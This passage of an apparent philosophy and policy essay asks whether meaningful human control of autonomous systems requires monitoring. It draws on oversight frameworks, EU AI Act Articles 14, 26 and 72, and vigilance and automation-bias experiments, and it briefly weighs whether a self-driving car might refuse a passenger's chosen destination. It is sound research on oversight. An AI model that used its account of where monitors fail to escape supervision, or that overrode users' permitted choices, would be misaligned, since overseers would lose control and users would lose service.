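The tracking condition does not specify which kind of reason the system should respond to. Veluwenkamp distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires on which a person acts, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

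Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons to be under meaningful human control. The account draws its appeal from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, on which a drug addict may lack control over taking drugs because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, even though she has motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire for the drug. Similarly, a car that perfectly followed a reckless driver's wishes would respond to the driver's motivating reasons but not to the good reasons to drive safely.

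Kozlovski replies that this could give machines too much authority. If a gambler tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, he has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One remedy is to limit which reasons the car considers. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. Kozlovski suggests such a domain could exclude a passenger's choice of destination from the car's assessment.

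If Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons, an overseer has to judge whether a machine is under control by comparing its behaviour with what there was good reason to do, not just by asking whether its users are satisfied.

Veluwenkamp also argues that a person in the loop may have the *causal power* to stop a process but lack *epistemic access*, meaning enough information to assess what the machine recommends. She may then not know when to intervene, and he thinks she needs this knowledge before anyone can appropriately hold her responsible for her decision.

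Veluwenkamp also doubts that the tracking condition can identify who is responsible. That braking would save a life is plausibly a reason for everyone, so a car that responds to it does not respond to one person's reasons rather than another's. He prefers to use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible. On this view, monitoring could affect who is responsible only through the tracing condition.

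### An argument for a third condition

The case for making monitoring a separate requirement can take the following form:

1. A machine that can do serious harm is under meaningful human control only if some human *would* correct a serious error in its behaviour. It is not enough that she *could*.
2. Someone who is not monitoring the machine would correct a serious error only by luck.
3. Someone who would correct an error only by luck does not meet the standard in premise 1.
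4. So the machine is under meaningful human control only if some human monitors it, and the power to intervene is not enough.

The main support for the first premise comes from the account itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refuse to credit the husky classifier with recognizing wolves, because it would have given the wrong answer if the background had been different. Similarly, if the bus operator with the phone happens to look up just as the bus drifts towards a cyclist, and presses the button, she prevents the collision, but she would not have seen the cyclist if he had come ten seconds later. It would be odd to require robustness of the machine but not of its human overseer. Yet the tracing condition requires only that a human understand the system or be *in a position* to understand it.

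The premise covers only errors that somebody could recognize. Hitting a cyclist is wrong on any sensible ranking of reasons, but in Kozlovski's example of a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, the reasons may support either choice. A doctor monitoring the system could find nothing to correct and still wonder whether to object. Kozlovski thinks this uncertainty may discourage people from challenging a machine's recommendations, so a monitor can become passive even while paying attention.

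What counts as one error also affects which version of the thesis the argument supports. If the error is this bus drifting towards this cyclist, only real-time monitoring can help the cyclist, so the argument supports the strong version. If the error is a fault that makes such buses misread cyclists, an engineer who reviews last month's journeys could correct it, so the argument supports only the moderate version, which requires an identified person or organisation to monitor in some form.

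### A machine that needs no correction

A defender of the tracking condition will question the first premise, asking why there should be a human who would correct the machine if good design ensures that it responds to the relevant reasons unaided. The bus in the fenced lane does not seem to be out of control whenever its operator looks away. And if a bus would hit cyclists unless someone watched it, the tracking condition already requires a watcher or some substitute. Monitoring would then be a means of satisfying that condition, and no separate monitoring condition would be needed.

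Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that some systems process data too fast for humans to monitor. They also warn against overrating human control, since human drivers can be drunk and self-driving cars cannot. If human control required a person who could correct each error as it happened, automatic emergency braking would not qualify, although hardly anyone would think that people had lost control of their brakes.

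The best counter-reply is that design only deals with failures that somebody foresaw. The developers of the husky classifier could have inspected its results on their own photographs for a week without discovering that it relied on snow. A lorry can knock down part of a fence overnight and let cyclists through. Showing that a system responds to reasons requires evidence of how it performs, and that evidence goes out of date when the software, the road or the enemy's tactics change. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the system, just as somebody has to inspect lifts that run unwatched.

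Calvert tries to turn the philosophical account into guidance for engineers. He derives nine principles, including tracking and tracing, from work on weapons, driving, healthcare and related ideas about human control. One principle covers evaluation, including the monitoring of systems already in use, and another covers updating, so that regulators or designers can act on what evaluation finds. He also adds redundancy, meaning built-in safeguards in case something fails, which he says the existing theory lacks. Because the principles synthesize other people's work, they are weak evidence about what makes machines safer. But they also suggest that an engineer who wants to apply tracking and tracing soon has to ask who will check how the machine is performing.

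The strong version does not hold up against the fenced bus and the emergency brake, which are plausible counterexamples. The moderate version holds up if review over time counts as monitoring. It even covers the missile, because an army can examine how earlier missiles of the same type performed, although nobody can usefully monitor one in flight. A machine used only once would be a harder case, because there would be no record to review and no later use to correct.

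### An alarm instead of a watcher

The second premise is also open to attack. As stated, it is false, because an operator can rely on an alarm's monitoring instead of her own. If she is reading a novel when a reliable alarm alerts her to an error, and she then corrects it, her correction is not a matter of luck. Alert-based supervision, as in a Level 3 car, is based on this idea.

An alarm can miss situations in which the driver is needed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary car whose driver must stay alert at all times, though the car does not check whether she does. When she needs to intervene, the car shows a message and sounds a loud signal. It recognizes objects using machine learning, based on data from public roads. If that software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, and the alarm depends on the same software, the alarm will stay silent because the software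 has not detected a hazard.

Watching the road prevents more harm when the alarm misses more errors. Suppose the alarm sounds for 70 of 100 serious errors, and the driver corrects 90 per cent of those, or 63. Of the 30 silent errors, she corrects half if she is watching the road and 5 per cent if she is reading. In total she corrects 78 errors if she watches and 64.5 if she reads, so watching prevents 13.5 more harms. If the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 errors, the totals are 89.6 and 89.15, a difference of only 0.45. These invented figures assume that she can sustain her attention, which is optimistic.

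The weak version of the thesis still holds, since it requires only that something reliable monitor the machine, and a good alarm does that. Calvert mentions the possibility of AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and nothing in the argument so far rules that out. The moderate version also holds, because the arithmetic shows that whether the driver may read depends on how many errors the alarm misses, and someone has to compare the alarm's record with what happened on the road to find that number. Real-time human monitoring is necessary only for machines whose alarms are known to miss many errors that an attentive person could catch.

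### The informed human

A third reply accepts that somebody has to be informed but says that the tracing condition already ensures this, because it requires a human who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing requires somebody involved in designing or using the system to be always able and motivated to stop harm before it happens, in addition to identifying someone to blame after an accident. Such a person would presumably monitor the system if doing so could prevent harm.

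But someone can understand a system in general without knowing what it is doing now. The engineer who designed the bus's braking still satisfies the tracing condition if she is asleep while the bus drives towards a cyclist, because she understands the braking system's capabilities and accepts that others may blame her. Similarly, the pilot may have inspected the collision-avoidance system properly before take-off and still need to know, an hour later, whether it is responding to the plane in front of him.

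Kozlovski notes that the account deliberately leaves open how much understanding tracing requires. Knowing how the system typically behaves may be enough, or expert knowledge of its inner logic may be necessary. Neither kind of knowledge includes the system's present state. Extending "understanding" to include that state would bring back the strong version of the thesis, under which the engineer of a fenced bus would have to stay awake whenever it ran.

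The reply is stronger against the moderate version. An engineer who understood the bus in March may no longer understand it in September, after three software updates and a change of route. To keep satisfying the tracing condition, she or somebody who reports to her has to keep learning how the bus performs. The tracing condition therefore seems to imply review over time for a system that changes or whose surroundings change. The moderate version is still true, but it looks more like a consequence of applying the tracing condition for as long as the machine is in use than like a third condition. The remaining reason to treat it as separate is that it gives an identified person or organisation a duty to find out what the tracing condition requires somebody to understand.

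Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system, which limits who can be identified as responsible. If a company assigns an operator to monitor forty buses on one screen, she has the duty to monitor them but not the ability.

### Control gaps

All these arguments assume that dangerous machines need meaningful human control. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp have argued since 2023 that the concern about responsibility gaps, which made such control seem necessary, is misplaced. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. They argue that this idea is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. In their view, either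 the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or someone, such as a negligent engineer, is indirectly to blame.

In their view, the real problem is a *control gap*. An agent has one if its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine without moral understanding. In practice, it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, while a sober and careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if she kills someone. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent control gaps, and are to blame if they neglect it.

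Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a gap:

- Turn the machine into a moral agent.
- Give its operators meaningful human control, so that they can intervene and prevent mistakes.
- Use safety engineering, which surrounds the machine with barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage.
- Restrict where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

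The last two reduce the risk, and so the amount of control that the machine needs. On this view, the fence around the bus lane is an *alternative* to meaningful human control, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that it helps keep the bus under such control. Both sides could agree about whether the bus is safe enough to run, but they disagree about whether a machine can do without meaningful human control.

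If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right, safety engineering shows that some machines may not need meaningful human control, but it does not refute the claim that such control requires monitoring. Someone concerned mainly with cyclists' safety could then ask whether the risk would be acceptable without monitoring, rather than whether monitoring is part of control.

This would still leave a role for monitoring. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a control gap can be latent, since a badly designed machine can run for years without an accident. Its designers still have a duty to close the gap, which they can hardly do without finding it. For a simple device in a closed space, testing before use could be enough to find it, and the moderate version would then fail as a universal requirement for safe use. For a car on public roads or a weapon in a changing war, tests are unlikely to reveal every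 gap, so the duty to close control gaps includes a duty to keep looking for them.

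## Conditions for effective oversight and the EU AI Act

The tracking and tracing conditions do not mention monitoring, so anyone who thinks control requires it has to argue for it. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists who study *human oversight* start instead by asking what a person needs to reduce the risks of a machine that is already running, and several of them include monitoring in the definition of the overseer's job. Their work is the best support for a separate monitoring requirement, and the EU AI Act separates monitoring from intervention in a similar way.

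### One operator and four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of what the system is doing, which risks are present and what each possible intervention would do;
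- *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through;
- *fitting intentions*, a wish to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Suppose the operator of the shuttle bus has all four. The bus fails to recognize a cyclist in the rain. She sees this on her screen, knows that the stop button will halt the bus in time, and presses it.

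Now suppose the button has no effect. She sees the collision coming but cannot prevent it, because she lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option".

If the stop button works but the video has frozen on an empty road, she lacks epistemic access. She is alert and willing to stop the bus but sees no reason to. She would also lack epistemic access if the video were live but she wrongly believed that the bus would stop by itself.

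Self-control can fail even when the other conditions for effective oversight are met, as when an overseer's mind wanders hours into an uneventful shift. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus, the oversight is ineffective because of the job rather than a flaw in the person's character.

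Finally, suppose her bonus depends on buses running on time. She sees the cyclist, guesses that he will probably move, and lets the bus carry on. She has monitored the bus well, but her intentions do not fit her role.

Monitoring fails when the video freezes and when the overseer's mind wanders, but not in the other two cases, so it does not correspond to any single condition. Sterz and colleagues require the knowledge that monitoring normally provides, and a reliable alarm could provide some of it instead. They describe monitoring system performance as an additional task that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight itself. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their requirement that she know what state the system is in, since someone or something has to observe the bus for her to know that.

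Their account of blame offers a better argument for separate monitoring. They claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Taken literally, this means that the operator who is looking at her phone is not responsible for failing to stop the bus, because she does not know it is heading for the cyclist and so lacks epistemic access.

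The natural fix is to apply the conditions to an earlier moment. When the operator picked up the phone, she knew she was supposed to be watching and was able to do so. She was therefore responsible for not monitoring, and her responsibility for the collision comes from that, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash comes from his drinking. The operator whose video froze did nothing comparable. Distinguishing the two cases requires treating monitoring as something a person can be responsible for in itself, even if preventing the harm required only knowledge. By the same reasoning, the operator in her sixth hour is not to blame if nobody could have stayed attentive for that long.

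### Monitoring and intervention as two processes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives monitoring a more explicit place in its framework, which was developed after a research seminar in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so a passenger who happens to be watching the road is not overseeing the bus.

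The framework gives monitoring three preconditions and intervention two. An operator could lack any one of them.

| Process | Precondition | How the shuttle operator could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The relevant information is available | The video reaches her ten seconds late |
| Monitoring | She can detect it | The cyclist is a speck in one of twelve windows on her screen |
| Monitoring | She interprets it correctly | She takes a sensor failure for ordinary braking |
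| Intervention | She is capable of acting | She needs a manager's permission to stop the bus |
| Intervention | The action is feasible in the circumstances | Stopping now would leave the bus on a level crossing |

Separating the conditions helps a company find out what to fix, because giving her the authority to stop the bus does nothing about the speck on the screen.

However, the two processes are not fully independent. Gaube and colleagues include a correct understanding of the situation, informed by monitoring, in the capability to intervene. The operator with the dead button can monitor well without being able to intervene, but no operator is fully capable of intervening unless she knows from monitoring what is happening. A colleague or an alarm could do that monitoring for her.

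Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers, each with its own monitoring and intervention. In their medical example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient provides *real-time* oversight. A designer who looks for declining accuracy over many scans and retrains the software provides *systemic* oversight. A hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining provides *compliance* oversight. The radiologist can also report a pattern she cannot correct herself, which links the layers. De Jong found no such link between the owner of a private car and its manufacturer.

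They turned the framework into a template for describing who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that having two designated overseers would diffuse responsibility. An organisation can thus assign the duty to monitor and still have nobody doing it. The trials showed that people could use the template to find such problems, but did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

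A definition also cannot settle whether *control* requires monitoring. Someone who thinks the bus in the fenced lane is under meaningful human control can accept the whole framework and say the bus is controlled without anyone overseeing it. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms when they describe oversight, but meaningful oversight may be only one way of achieving meaningful control. Gaube and colleagues place oversight within a larger system of risk management because oversight cannot deal with every risk. For systems of many interacting AI agents, they accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that people may have to set limits before deployment instead.

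### Watching without intervening

According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared and in a position to both monitor and intervene. A person who clicks "approve" on every output without thinking is therefore not an overseer, even though no output takes effect without her approval. They admit it is hard to specify how much an overseer must reduce the risk, because there is no ground truth for what is safe enough.

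An operator who watches through a quiet night and rightly does nothing doesn't change any of the bus's journeys, but Baum and Laux say that she changes the "modal profile" of what the bus does, meaning what would have happened if things had gone differently. The argument for a third condition began with a very similar requirement, that some human *would* correct a serious error, not merely be able to.

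This also makes neglect hard to detect, because the record of such a night would look the same if she had slept. To detect it, her employer would have to observe her, or stage an error and see whether she responds.

### Setting limits in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of oversight: *synchronous* (correction in real time), *asynchronous* (periodic review), and *anticipatory* (setting limits beforehand). Only synchronous oversight can change an individual decision, while the other two change the process that produces decisions.

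For Baum and Laux, anticipatory oversight requires that a human be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise its limits accordingly. The limits themselves can work without monitoring. If the company caps the bus at 15 kilometres an hour near a school, the cap works whether or not anyone is watching. But every design choice restricts what a machine can do later, and Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory oversight from ordinary design mainly by this ability to inspect and revise. They also require that the limits suit a particular setting and apply to a system in operation. If nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, they count it as design.

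Monitoring has therefore moved from the journey itself to the time between journeys. The longer the company waits to review its records, the more harm a badly set limit can do before the company finds it. In an invented example, a cap that is too high causes one collision in every 1,000 journeys, and the fleet makes 200 journeys a day. If the first review reveals the problem, the company can expect 1.4 collisions before then with weekly reviews, or 18 with reviews every 90 days. A badly set limit would take longer to find if its effects were rarer or less visible.

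Baum and Laux's wording requires only that the human *can* inspect the system. A manager who sets the cap and never opens the records still has that ability, but she will not know when the cap needs changing, so in practice the cap becomes a fixed design choice. Setting limits in advance can replace real-time monitoring, but it can replace review only if the machine and its surroundings are stable enough for the original tests to remain valid.

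### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, who use them under their own authority. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment, credit assessment or medical devices. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Act's first substantive amendment.

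Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose of oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

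Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Function |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Mainly monitoring |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Monitoring and intervention judgement |
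| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Intervention judgement |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervention judgement and intervention |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Intervention |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

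The list separates monitoring from the power to intervene. A system with a working stop button but no display would satisfy point (e) and fail point (a). aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, also treats making a system monitorable as a separate obligation, and links almost all the engineering practices it presents to that obligation.

Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) with epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the list because the law regulates conduct, although its penalties give people a motive to comply. They also criticize the list for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. The list also omits the system's input. For example, a recruiter checking a ranking of job applicants may fully understand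 the scores but not know that the software misread half the CVs.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Many readers take that wording to require human approval before a decision takes effect, and an official who signs whatever the computer recommends may seem to satisfy that requirement. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux think needs a switch for human intervention and someone ready to use it. They conclude that Article 14 may protect people better, even though it lets the machine act without approval.

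### Duties to monitor in Articles 26 and 72

Article 14 requires providers to make monitoring possible. A provider that supplies an excellent dashboard may therefore have complied in full even if the deployer has no one watching it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. A deployer that left the control room empty would therefore be in breach. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and does not require anyone to watch continuously. If the instructions call for a weekly check of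 the logs, that may be enough.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*. They must collect and analyse data, partly from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. This review over time resembles the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe. The European Commission has to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

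The three articles together come close to the moderate version of the thesis. They require identified organisations to monitor and the deployer to name people with the authority to oversee, but they do not require real-time human monitoring of every system. Legislators may have had practical reasons for this arrangement, so the Act is evidence of what they considered prudent but does not show what meaningful control consists in.

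### Weapons, vehicles and dates

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

Cars and buses are also mostly outside the Act, because the EU regulates their safety through type approval, in which an authority approves a model of vehicle before sale. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI systems covered by type-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain further rules on vehicle safety. Those requirements include Article 14, which requires that people be able to monitor a system, but not Articles 26 and 72, which impose duties to monitor it. Type-approval law may impose monitoring duties of its own.

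The deployer's duties would not apply to a private motorist in any case. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, even to recruitment software. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under the Act's list of product safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Nobody can therefore say yet how courts and regulators will apply the duties.

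### Demanding what people cannot do

Critics object that such laws rely on abilities that people do not have. Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studied 41 policy documents on human oversight. He found too little evidence that people can reliably catch a machine's errors, and argued that governments should have such evidence before relying on people to do so. Organisations also often introduce a machine because it outperforms the people they then ask to correct it.

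*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but argues that the Act's version rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and knowledge, and could create an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues share this concern, noting that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and that employers may worsen the problem with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a machine's output. When something goes wrong, the overseer can become a scapegoat for the designer or the organisation.

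One reply is that the objection misidentifies who has the duty. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 binds the deployer, and neither requires the overseer to stay alert for eight hours. If no ordinary person could do the job, the fault lies with whoever designed or assigned it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggests what such duties might involve. It reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for errors the AI was likely to make or concentrated on borderline cases. They wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were,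 understand how the AI reached its results, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. The analysis is qualitative, and grading tests is very different from monitoring a bus, so the study offers suggestions for employers but does not prove that better-designed jobs prevent accidents.

Employers can also discourage intervention by accident. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may leave a bad output alone if she doubts she could explain her decision. The reporting rule, though meant to make her accountable, would then make her oversight less effective.

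The reply protects overseers from unfair blame, but it does not enable them to do an impossible task. If people still could not oversee a high-risk system effectively with better screens, shorter shifts and more training, the system would not meet paragraph 1 of Article 14, and on a literal reading the provider could not lawfully sell it. That rule would be strict, but sensible if the remaining risks are serious. However, phrases such as "appropriate and proportionate" let providers argue for a weaker one. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will eventually have to decide what "effectively" means. How strict the requirement is in practice will depend largely on whether courts ask for proof that overseers notice errors or only that someone was present.

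## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A rule that someone must watch a machine assumes that people can watch machines well. Psychologists have tested this since the 1940s and have mostly found that people monitor poorly during long, uneventful watches. These results do not refute the strong version of the thesis, which requires a human to monitor the machine in real time. A defender can reply that a machine nobody can monitor reliably is not under meaningful human control, but she would then have to say the same about many machines that people already rely on.

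### Keeping watch for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were extensively trained and highly motivated, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "clock test", published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

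Later experimenters found this vigilance decrement in a wide range of tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, includes results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. The share of signals detected fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one laboratory, and from roughly 70 to just over 50 per cent in the other two. The 0.4 chance of noticing in the shuttle example is lower than any of these figures, but a shuttle would presumably go wrong far fewer than 30 times an hour, and people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer.

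An observer can miss a signal for several reasons. Signal detection theory distinguishes her *sensitivity*, how well she can tell signals from everything else, from her *criterion*, how much evidence she needs before she reports one. With a stricter criterion, she misses more signals but also raises fewer false alarms. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of the two changes during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion becomes stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity falls. The observer may also miss signals because she looked away or started daydreaming. She reports nothing during such a lapse, which in the data looks much like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

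Someone who sees a doubtful movement and lets it pass is still monitoring, unlike someone who is daydreaming, but her judgement about when to intervene has changed. That change may be reasonable, since people learn during a watch how rare the signals are. An employer who treated both people as lazy would misunderstand the one who is still monitoring.

### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. When little happens, people can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour, but operators have to monitor for much longer. When they take over, something unusual has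 gone wrong, and the skills they need have faded through lack of practice.

Bainbridge considered an alarm as the obvious remedy and asked who would notice if it stopped working. She also pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person, no person can check each one in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

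In 2013 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different kinds of automation. More automation improved routine performance, but it also left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. Better automation therefore still needs a good supervisor, even though it gives her less practice.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation *complacency* means checking an automated function too little because one assumes it is working. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, in which the operator does nothing because no alarm sounded, or an error of commission, in which she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The two ideas overlap, since a complacent operator is likely to make errors of omission.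 But an operator who makes an error of commission may have had all the evidence and judged it badly.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested complacency with 24 adults on a simplified flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected them when they drifted. Each ten-minute period had 16 malfunctions. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. For some participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

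The people whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the computer missed. Those whose automation was constant caught far fewer. Within the constant group, people whose computer caught 14 malfunctions did not perform significantly differently from those whose computer caught 9, so the computer's consistency, rather than its quality, seems to have made them less watchful. When the computer stopped correcting anything for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

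The instructions had told everyone to concentrate on the two manual tasks, so participants may have been saving their attention for those. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) supports this explanation. It reports two experiments on the same simulation, with 40 participants. Constant reliability again led to worse detection after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Giving the shuttle operator no other work would therefore probably help, but Mackworth's participants also had only one task, and their performance still got worse.

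### Eyes on the obstacle

An operator looking at the right place can still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each sat behind the wheel for 30 minutes while the car drove itself round a test track, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. This obstacle had been briefly visible several seconds earlier.

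The first 30 drivers received only a brief instruction to supervise the car, which braked by itself for the obstacle. Eleven of them looked away from the road at least once for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The other 76 had a car that neither braked nor warned them, but they received detailed instructions about its limitations and reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed these 76 drivers more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The crashes were spread across all the conditions.

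| Preparation | Hands on the wheel | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Optional | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Optional | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Optional | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Required | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Required | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed, and the crash rate did not differ statistically significantly between conditions. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from training or from holding the wheel. Still, drivers given the classroom training had been told specifically that the car did not detect objects on the road, and drivers who had to hold the wheel did not start steering earlier than the others.

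All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realized too late that it would not. In the terms of the shuttle calculation, the chance of noticing was close to 1, but the chance of avoiding the obstacle was only 0.72. Failures to judge correctly or act in time must account for nearly all of the difference.

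This is the best experimental reason for treating intervention judgement as separate from monitoring, though the two are not completely separate. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed after classroom training had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis which found that about 70 per cent of all those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half-hour. A driver who has watched poorly for that long may understand less about what the car can do, even if she is looking at the right place when it matters.

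The two groups differed more sharply in their trust. After the test, 46 drivers said they had trusted the car highly to handle the obstacle, and 21 of them crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Drivers with high trust typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. The drivers rated their trust after they knew the outcome, so some who crashed may have claimed high trust as an excuse.

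A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared drivers who drove manually with drivers who supervised a car that needed no hands on the wheel. When a hazard developed, the supervising drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. In one case, automation also seemed to affect how soon drivers looked at a pedestrian, but the experimenters suspect this result was a statistical fluke. Here too, most of the delay seems to have come between looking and acting.

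### When to step in

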